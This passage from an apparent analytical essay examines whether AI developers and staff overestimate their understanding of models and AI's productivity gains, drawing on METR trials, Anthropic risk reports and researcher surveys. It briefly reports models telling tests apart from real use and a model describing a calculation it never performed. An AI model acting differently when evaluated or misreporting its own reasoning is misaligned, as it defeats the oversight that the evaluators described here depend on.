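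HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a reprint of Aalto's announcement, quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data don't support a claim that strong, because nobody tested the participants' AI literacy. The result links one self-rating to another, as the American survey did with self-rated maths and overrated financial knowledge. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their paper. To show that knowledge of AI makes people overrate themselves, they would have to give the same participants a performance test of AI literacy and find that the high scorers overestimated more.

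Still, these correlations suggest that if a company chose AI evaluators by their self-rated understanding of the technology, it would get people who were no better at the task and slightly worse at knowing how well they had done.

### How far this carries over to developers

The size of the overestimation in the Aalto study probably doesn't carry over to developers. It came largely from believing that ChatGPT was better at logic problems than it was, and a developer who has seen the model's benchmark scores would not make that mistake. Developers are more likely to share the difficulty of telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on problems they can't solve themselves, because knowing that a model is right two-thirds of the time doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

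The survey of data scientists studied people closer to AI experts, but they spent about 44 minutes on someone else's model, using a tool that many of them barely knew. A developer who has worked on her own model for months should notice more faults, but she may also be more attached to her explanations of it. The model in the survey had few enough inputs to list on one chart, which isn't possible for a language model. If data scientists accepted scrambled explanations of incomes, which everybody knows something about, they would presumably find it harder to reject a wrong explanation of a language model's internals, where common sense is little help.

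Researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes that lay people's grasp of how things work is coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, responds to the charge that scientists in general suffer from such illusions. He argues that every explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional and try to refute them are aware of this. He recommends formal models and preregistration (writing down a study's hypotheses and methods before collecting the data). He is arguing about good scientific practice, not measuring how scientists rate themselves.

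Developers may also answer a different question from the one on the survey. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "how does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which button to press. A developer who rates her understanding of a model at 6 out of 7 may be rating how well she can train it, prompt it and fix its usual faults, and that rating may well be accurate. It would be too high only if she meant that she understood why the model behaves as it does. Researchers would need to ask about the two kinds of understanding separately and test each one.

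Looking things up can have a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that this illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. Developers can now ask AI assistants to explain any part of their code. If the paper is right, some of them will count those explanations as their own knowledge and would score lower than they expect on a test taken without the assistant.

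## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work

People who use an AI assistant every day form an opinion of how much time it saves them, and researchers can check that opinion by timing work done with and without the assistant. METR, the evaluation organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, has done this with software developers, most of whom use AI models but don't build them. AI companies also ask their own staff how much time AI saves them, and at least one has used the answers as evidence about safety.

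### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on software projects they already knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took. Because METR randomised tasks instead of people, the result doesn't depend on faster programmers ending up in one group by chance.

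Before the work began, METR asked the developers to predict how AI would change their task times. It also asked economists and machine learning experts who weren't taking part to predict the effect on the developers. Afterwards, it asked the developers to estimate what the effect had been.

| Who | When | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Before | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts | Before | 38% shorter |
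| Developers | Before | 24% shorter |
| Developers | After | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | | 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. This gap of 39 percentage points is better established than the slowdown. Even if AI made almost no difference to task times, as at the favourable end of the interval, the developers would still have overestimated the speedup by 22 points.

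The developers had little chance of noticing the slowdown. Each did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. If a developer's tasks commonly differ in length by a factor of two or three, chance alone could easily make one set of eight average 50 percent longer than the other. Even a developer with perfect records of her own work couldn't have detected a 19 percent slowdown. "I don't know" would have been the accurate answer, but the published comparison uses single best estimates, so it doesn't show how many developers would have given it.

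Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would have made some developers too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and their errors would have partly cancelled out. As a group, the developers seem to have kept their original opinion. In Moore and Healy's formula, people who have just done a quiz estimate their score by combining their earlier expectation with a rough feeling of how it went. If the developers' feelings were accurate on average, they would arrive at an estimate of 80 minutes by giving 91 percent of the weight to their original forecast of 76 minutes and 9 percent to the 119 minutes the work actually took.

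The developers may also have felt faster because they judged their progress by how much code they had written. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that the ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI allowed wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it.

The effect of AI also varied a lot around the average. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates an average slowdown of 10 to 20 percent and a 66 to 79 percent probability of a slowdown. It also finds the data compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns, so some people who say AI made them much faster in 2025 may be right.

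The machine learning experts expected too much of AI here, whereas experts in most of the forecasting studies expected too little. Both errors can occur because a model can do far better than expected on self-contained test problems and still be of little help to someone who has spent years on a large program and knows what its other maintainers will accept.

According to METR, this is the only study that collected both self-reports and experimental results on the same measure from the same people. Nearly all claims about the size of the gap between self-reported and measured effects of AI on working speed therefore rest on data from 16 programmers using early-2025 tools.

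### Why the result no longer describes the present

METR (2026) tried to update the trial with a second experiment, which began in August 2025. The 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, submitted more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. They took the new developers 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

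The study was difficult to run because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the difficulty.

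Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. If she submits all ten to the experiment, the total falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67 percent. If she leaves out the two long ones, the experiment will measure a saving of 10 percent.

Recording the time had become harder too. Developers who set an AI agent to work often did something unrelated while they waited, and some couldn't say how long they had spent on each task. METR concluded that its data gave only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and started redesigning the study.

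Kwa takes developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign that it was now really helping them. That is plausible, and METR's conversations with participants support it. But the developers studied in early 2025 also believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so people's reluctance to give up a tool doesn't show how much faster it makes them. Without a reliable figure for the true speed-up, nobody can say whether the 39-point gap has shrunk, disappeared or reversed.

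### Speed and value

If the developer with the 20-hour tasks would never have spent that long on them, because they weren't worth it, then AI hasn't saved her 36 hours.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. For value, it asked in three ways how much more useful work they were producing with AI. For example, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

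Both answers could be correct. A researcher might spend 20 hours of her week on her main project at her old pace, and the other 20 building charts and dashboards with AI at ten times her old pace. Without AI, the same output would have taken her 20 + 200 = 220 hours, so she can truthfully say she is 5.5 times as fast. But if an old hour's worth of dashboards is worth only a tenth as much as an hour on the main project, her week is worth 20 + 20 = 40 hours on the main project, the same as before. The threefold speed-up in the survey therefore doesn't prove that anyone overestimated, but a company can't find out whether its research is progressing faster by asking people how much faster they work.

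There are also reasons to doubt the value figures. METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of two people's work and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others, thought one did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, and lacked the information to judge the remaining two. The median respondent also put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though the trial studied different people and measured time instead of value.

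The sample wasn't representative. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, while its own staff and their acquaintances replied far more often. People who used AI more reported larger gains, which could mean that they benefit more or that people who believe in the tools use them more. The median participant said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, and it is better evidence that people believe their estimates than that the estimates are accurate.

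METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have lowered their answers because they knew about the 2025 trial, which could have brought them closer to the truth or taken them too far. Or the difference may be real, because AI suits their work less or because they can't easily switch to the kinds of task where it helps most. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff had corrected a real bias.

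If that's right, it is encouraging, because people could improve their self-ratings by learning how wrong others have been. But nobody has timed METR's staff with and without AI, so their low answers in the survey could reflect either the right amount of correction or too much. The 2025 result would also be a poor guide to how much they should correct in 2026, when the tools were much better.

### Staff surveys as safety evidence

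Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One concern is that a model might automate research and development, including the development of more capable AI. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including a survey of how staff used the model.

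METR reviewed the argument and judged that the survey provided "little evidence" about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Company surveys of this model and its predecessor had fewer than 20 respondents each. Even if 19 people had all answered "no", up to about 15 percent of staff could have disagreed, assuming a random sample and the usual 95 percent confidence level. A single miscounted answer also affects the result more in a sample this small. A larger survey would reduce only the error due to chance. If most employees misjudge the model in the same direction, surveying more of them would not correct that error.

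The 2025 result gives only limited reassurance about Anthropic's survey, in which employees said the model couldn't replace a researcher. Anthropic could have argued that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so the model should be even less capable than its employees said. But the developers in 2025 misjudged how much time AI saved them, while the survey asked whether a model with better tools could do a colleague's job. Experts have more often underestimated than overestimated what AI can do at all. Employees may also prefer answers that don't delay a release.

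METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had looked for the wrong thing, full automation of AI research. A model might speed up the research a great deal well before it could do it alone, and that could be dangerous too. Ruling out full automation is very little evidence against such a speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key area of research, even though it had been out for a while. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published an updated review to cover the changes.

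Anthropic later accepted at least part of the criticism. In March 2026 it surveyed 130 employees about a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that it quadrupled their output. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains. The sample was much larger this time, but the question was still vague. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the straightforward reading is that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. An employee who answered "four" may have meant only that she finished coding tasks four times as fast.

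For future surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity about the staff as a whole. These respondents would have more to draw on than one person's memory of working without AI, but no one has tested whether their answers are more accurate.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

Another way to check the staff's estimates is to measure whether the company's models are improving faster. METR spent eleven weeks on this at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with about 15 interviews and access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or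 3 times.

The public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

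Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. The 80 percent figure is also an expert judgment about what would have happened without AI, but METR is an outside group and had more data than any single employee uses to rate her own speed.

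These are the figures for Anthropic during 2026:

| Period | What the figure describes | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| March | Employees' median estimate of their own output | 4 |
| April to June | Code per contributor per day | 8 |
| October | Employees' average estimate of their own speed | About 12 |
| October | METR's estimate of how fast the models improve | About 2 |

The 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, in which people voted with emoji. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Slack normally shows who chose each emoji, so people could see their colleagues' answers before voting.

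The last two rows measure different things, so the gap between them can't be read as a sixfold overestimate. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the computers to run it. The size of any overestimate depends on how much of research progress comes from people's work and how much from computing power, and METR's own researchers give very different estimates of that split.

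Kwa uses this rule, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. By this rule, if Anthropic's researchers were 12 times as fast, progress would be 3.9 times as fast, so the polls' estimates look far too high. The discrepancy is smaller for the March survey, whose fourfold gain would imply overall progress 2.1 times as fast. In April, Anthropic stated that its acceleration was "well short" of a doubling. Either the staff overestimated their gain, or they weren't describing the speed of all their work.

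Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey, works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the 12 may be about right. AI models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some of the acceleration having other causes.

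Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of this number, or between 4 and 9. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so after several months of rapid progress they need an even larger speed-up to keep the same pace. Cotra estimates about 10, but stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

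An estimate of 12 is therefore either more than three times too high or nearly correct, depending on assumptions that nobody has tested well. Cotra also assumes the doubling. If the true acceleration were 1.4 times, the same reasoning would give a much smaller number. The agreement between 10 and 12 is some evidence for the estimate, but it would be more convincing if she had done the calculation before anyone knew the poll results.

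Kwa has also tried to estimate researchers' speed-up without asking them. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and she now produces eight times as much code, a standard economic model gives

researcher's speed-up = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The result barely changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. It changes more if AI writes code that is longer than necessary. After correcting for that, and for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code, Kwa gets an estimate between 1.84 and 2.08. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa's central estimate, for coding agents alone, is 2.5. That is well below the fourfold gain in the March survey, but Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, so the difference doesn't precisely measure the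 employees' error.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa, in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, thought this more likely to be too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public report made the company seem surer of its answer than it was. This overprecision was in the publication, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's researchers were overconfident.

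In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Some outside experts had underestimated AI's effect by more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In early 2025 people commonly overestimated how much AI helped, but by late 2026 several of those most aware of that mistake had underestimated it.

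### Is this a misunderstanding of the model?

A developer who thinks AI cuts her working time by 20 percent when it actually adds 19 percent is wrong about her work, but it's less clear that she misunderstands the model.

To estimate how much time AI saved her, a software developer has to know how long the task would have taken without it. That depends on her own habits and the state of the project, so she could get the estimate wrong even if she knew exactly which requests the model would fail at. She could also get it right by checking a log of her hours, with no idea of what the model can do. The people in METR's trial were users, and nobody asked them to explain or predict the model's behaviour. On this view, the trial belongs with research on how badly people estimate the length of tasks, and it has little bearing on how well AI developers know their systems.

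On the other hand, how much time people save or lose with AI depends largely on what the model produces. Before handing over a task, a developer has to judge whether the result will be usable. If she judges badly, she loses time correcting it. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) found that when an AI agent was given a small set of tasks from the trial, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A developer who took passing the tests as a sign that the work was nearly finished would therefore overrate both the model and the time it saved her.

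The forecasts from outside machine learning experts also support this side. These experts predicted that tasks would take 38 percent less time, but they weren't rating their own speed, so misjudging it can't explain their error. They must have misjudged the model, the developers' work or how the model would fit into that work.

Kwa attributes part of the developers' error to inexperience with AI, which he points out wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. This suggests that practice would correct that part. He thinks another part could persist among experts, because writing code with AI is often more fun than writing it by hand, and people may spend more time on it than the results justify.

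An experiment could separate developers' errors about the model from errors about their own work. Before each task, a developer would estimate the probability that the model's first attempt will pass review without changes, and how long the task will take with and without AI. If her probabilities were well calibrated but her time estimates were wrong, she would understand the model well enough but misjudge her own work. If her probabilities were wrong too, she would have misjudged the model. Most of the work in running the experiment would be reviewing, which the project has to do anyway.

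Until someone runs it, the 39-point gap is good evidence that experienced programmers could misjudge AI's effect on their work in early 2025, but weak evidence about how well they understood the models. This distinction matters less than it might seem for the staff of AI companies. When Anthropic asks its researchers how much faster they have become, it wants to know the pace of its own research, and an employee can misjudge that even if she understands the model perfectly.

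## Where the comparison with financial literacy fails

The confidence gap in financial surveys depends on high self-ratings, but people who build AI models tend to rate their understanding low. Many say openly that they don't understand what they have built, so there would seem to be no inflated self-rating for a test to expose.

### Developers on their own understanding

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and called this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between the request and the reply. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million concepts represented inside one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they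 had found 3 percent at most.

His competitors agree. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told a summit in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported the remark in June 2025 and said that no AI company disputed the point. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and Semenova (2026), who research ways of explaining models, write that we lack a fundamental understanding of why models produce their outputs. The home page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, says of models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

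The admissions have continued as the models have improved. In July 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that engineers don't always know all the capabilities of their models (Cirrone, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control*). On September 1, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI's growing ability, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, wrote that checking models for hidden faults was getting really hard (both quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). A month later OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell New York's city council how big the risk from AI is, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

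Two of the leading interpretability teams have also moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives mostly practical reasons. The company needs to investigate misbehaviour now, and the newest models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write catches less. The change reflects the team's priorities and is only weak evidence that full understanding turned out to be too hard.

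These statements describe what the whole field knows, mostly about the internal causes of behaviour, whereas respondents to financial surveys rate their own knowledge on a scale. A developer could agree with every statement and still give herself 6 out of 7, because she knows far more than most people about a badly understood subject. The claim that "nobody understands these models" also can't be used to measure overplacement, since someone can believe it and still be convinced that she understands them better than 90 percent of her colleagues.

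### A claim that the problem was solved

The best-known claim to the contrary came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the US President in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models' hidden reasoning. The firm, which was arguing that open-source models could be trusted, made the same claim to the UK Parliament. Its co-signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack, who runs an AI company.

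*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts what happened next. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum, conceded when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Yudkowsky and Soares found no sign that anyone had corrected the record with either government. They are committed critics of the AI industry and have a strong motive to tell this story, but Casado and Carmack themselves admitted that the statement was false.

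Carmack apparently didn't believe the claim he signed, and he might have rated his own understanding modestly if anyone had asked. His case may therefore not be comparable to that of someone who rates their financial knowledge at 7 and then fails the quiz. It does show that prominent experts will sign a false statement about how well people understand AI, so signed statements shouldn't be used to measure what experts think they know.

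### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys at least ask everyone the same questions. The largest one on researchers' attitudes, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), received usable answers from 4,260 people in mid-2024. It asked them to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.8 percent mentioned the opacity of the models, and 1.6 percent doubted whether experts themselves understand AI, while 5.4 percent worried that the public doesn't understand it. On a separate question about trading accuracy against explanations, researchers cared less about explanations than the British public did. Their answers don't show whether they feel that they understand the models well enough or think that an accurate system is worth having even if nobody understands it.

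O'Donovan and colleagues also draw on an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away. They conclude that their survey supports this idea, but the data they report mostly show that researchers disagree with one another, which can happen even if every researcher is sure. Asked whether companies should be free to train models on public text and images, 5 percent of researchers answered "don't know", compared with 25 percent of the British public in a similar survey.

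An earlier survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal how well anyone would understand future systems. Only 20 percent gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical advanced system's choices. About 69 percent thought it likely that some systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people. As a group, these researchers were pessimistic about understanding, but 55 percent of them also attributed other people's concerns about AI risk largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This may be overplacement, but the researchers may well understand more than the people they had in mind, so establishing it would require testing both groups.

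Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to the financial self-rating. He asked 111 AI experts, mostly academics, how familiar they were with eight concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". These are the results for the four concepts from AI safety:

| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
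|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should aim for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

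The abstract describes the third figure in the last column as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the experts seem to know less than they said they did.

Field calls these ratings "knowledge" and "literacy", but he didn't test anyone. Including one invented concept would have shown how many people claim to know things that don't exist. The ratings could also be too low. About 43 percent of the experts reported little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data, but many of them probably apply it every week without using the name. And 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 63 percent said they barely knew the term for that idea, so some must have agreed with the idea without knowing the term well.

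Field suggests that some experts dismiss AI risk because they haven't read the research on it. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But 15 percent is only about four people out of 26, and people who already dismiss the risk have little reason to read about it. The survey does show that many AI experts admit to not knowing things in a neighbouring specialty. Financial surveys rarely find such low self-ratings, but they also don't ask about terms as specialised as coherent extrapolated volition.

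### Answers that go out of date

At 2 percent interest, $100 always grows to $110.41 in five years, but the correct answers to questions about AI are less stable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, tested American adults on what AI can do. It marked as correct the answers that AI can't run a successful company and can't experience genuine emotions. The first answer may become wrong at any time, and philosophers still argue about the second.

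Even well-chosen facts about AI go out of date quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), stated in February that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By May, METR had measured a model that could complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours 80 percent of the time.

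This can produce a confidence gap in someone who once knew everything on the test. Suppose a developer knows 20 facts about a model, and each new release changes 15 percent of them at random. After three releases, the share that still holds is

0.85³ = 0.61

or about 12 of the 20. If she expects to get 19 right, she will overestimate her score by seven questions, although she never misunderstood the model she worked on.

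Arguably, the developer should have known that facts about AI go out of date. If she were well calibrated, she would have lowered her confidence in each answer to about 61 percent, so she was overconfident, but about the pace of change. An examiner could distinguish this error from a misunderstanding of the system by asking every question about both the old version and the new one. Some financial facts, such as tax rules and mortgage rates, also change every year, but the designers of the financial quiz left them out so that the answer key would be permanent.

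Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use. This creates a harder problem, which has no financial equivalent because a savings account pays the same interest whether or not anyone is studying it. If a model refuses a request in a test but complies with a customer, a developer who correctly predicts how it treats customers will be marked wrong against the test result. The examiner can avoid this by asking only about the model's behaviour in the test, but then a good score may show little about how well the developer would predict its behaviour elsewhere.

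### Principles and particular systems

The financial literacy questions are about principles that apply to every bank. Most proposed tests for AI experts cover the behaviour of one system, such as which requests a given model will refuse. A developer who fails such a test may still understand language models in general very well, just as a person can be financially literate without knowing her neighbour's mortgage rate.

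An examiner could test principles instead, starting with the concepts in Field's survey. But nobody has shown that such a test would predict anything useful, such as whether AI experts make better decisions about models. Financial quizzes have some support of this kind, since people who score well tend to handle money better.

The stronger reply is that an AI company releases a particular model. An evaluator who calls that model safe is vouching for it, and her knowledge of other models helps only as far as it carries over. The fair financial comparison would then be a test of whether borrowers know the terms of their own mortgages, including how far their payments could rise. The test would need a different answer key for each borrower, but it would cover exactly what they need to know.

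Even for a single model, "understanding" can mean being able to predict its mistakes or knowing what causes them. People online once noticed that language models ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Anyone who had seen this could predict the mistake without knowing the cause. The research laboratory Transluce then looked inside a small model and found that some of the strongest activity on this question was associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of September 11. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that finding such a fault in a five-line program would have been trivial.

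Some experts reply that people rarely need this second kind of understanding. Fortune (2025) reports the argument that we rely on other people all day even though their minds are opaque too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, told VentureBeat that it is a fallacy to think we must understand a system's internals to use or regulate it responsibly. In his view, the important question is whether it performs reliably in real conditions. If he is right, a developer who knows when her model fails has the knowledge that matters, even if she can't explain the model, and an examiner should test for that knowledge.

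Kapoor is right about most everyday uses. The argument is weaker for rare failures, which may not show up in any reasonable number of trials. The comparison with people is also limited, because we have a lifetime's practice in predicting other people, and the public did much worse with language models in the study by Vafa and colleagues. Asking the model doesn't solve this. Fortune quotes Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, on a case in which a model's output described a calculation it had supposedly done, but his team found no trace of the calculation inside the model.

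### Who ends up in the sample

The main American financial survey reaches more than 25,000 adults, while several of the studies of AI professionals had 25 people or fewer. Field's study was larger, with 111 experts, but even with a random sample of that size, a result of 21 percent would be consistent with a true figure from about 13 to 29 percent.

His sample wasn't random, which matters more. Field estimates that one in ten of the people he contacted answered. If 21 percent of those who answered know a concept well, the share among everyone he contacted could be anywhere from about 2 percent (0.1 × 21), if none of the others know it, to about 92 percent (2 + 90), if they all do. The true share is surely far from both extremes, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that people who answer resemble people who don't. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came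 from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his own work, and they can hardly represent safety researchers in general.

A larger sample wouldn't fix this. O'Donovan and colleagues had nearly 40 times as many respondents as Field, but their response rate was 7.6 percent. They also had no complete list of AI researchers, so they invited people who had posted papers online. More than three-quarters of their respondents worked at universities or research organisations. All these samples probably include few developers at the leading companies, whose understanding matters most for safety.

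These problems rule out statements such as "40 percent of AI experts overrate themselves". Financial researchers can make similar statements about American adults with some confidence, though they also rely on volunteers from online panels. The problems matter less for other purposes. A good experiment on 16 people can show that a misjudgement is possible and roughly how it arises. A company that wants to know whether its own 40 evaluators are overconfident can test all of them instead of a sample.

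### Reasons to sound sure, or unsure

A person who rates her financial knowledge in an anonymous survey gains nothing by answering 7 instead of 4, except perhaps a better opinion of herself. AI companies can gain from their public statements, and it isn't obvious whether this leads them to overstate or understate their understanding. Confidence reassures customers and may keep regulators away, as Andreessen Horowitz presumably hoped. Humility makes the technology sound powerful and the company sound responsible, and it gives the company an excuse if something goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and advertised it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in the same week that Altman wrote that no one fully understood the consequences of AI. In his essay on how little anyone understands AI, Amodei also says that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage,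 especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations.

A chief executive's statement shouldn't count as a self-rating in either direction, but it would be too cynical to ignore all such statements. The companies, academics with no model to sell, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop, all agree that the field doesn't understand its models' internal workings. Explainability researchers benefit if others see the problem as unsolved, but it's hard to think of a motive that all of these people share. Their agreement is good evidence for the claim, but it is little evidence of whether individual developers know the limits of their own understanding.

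To test whether developers overrate their understanding, a researcher would do better to ask them in private for probabilities on questions she can score. A scoring rule like the Brier score rewards honest answers, and answers given in private don't affect a company's share price.

### Modest in general, overprecise in particular

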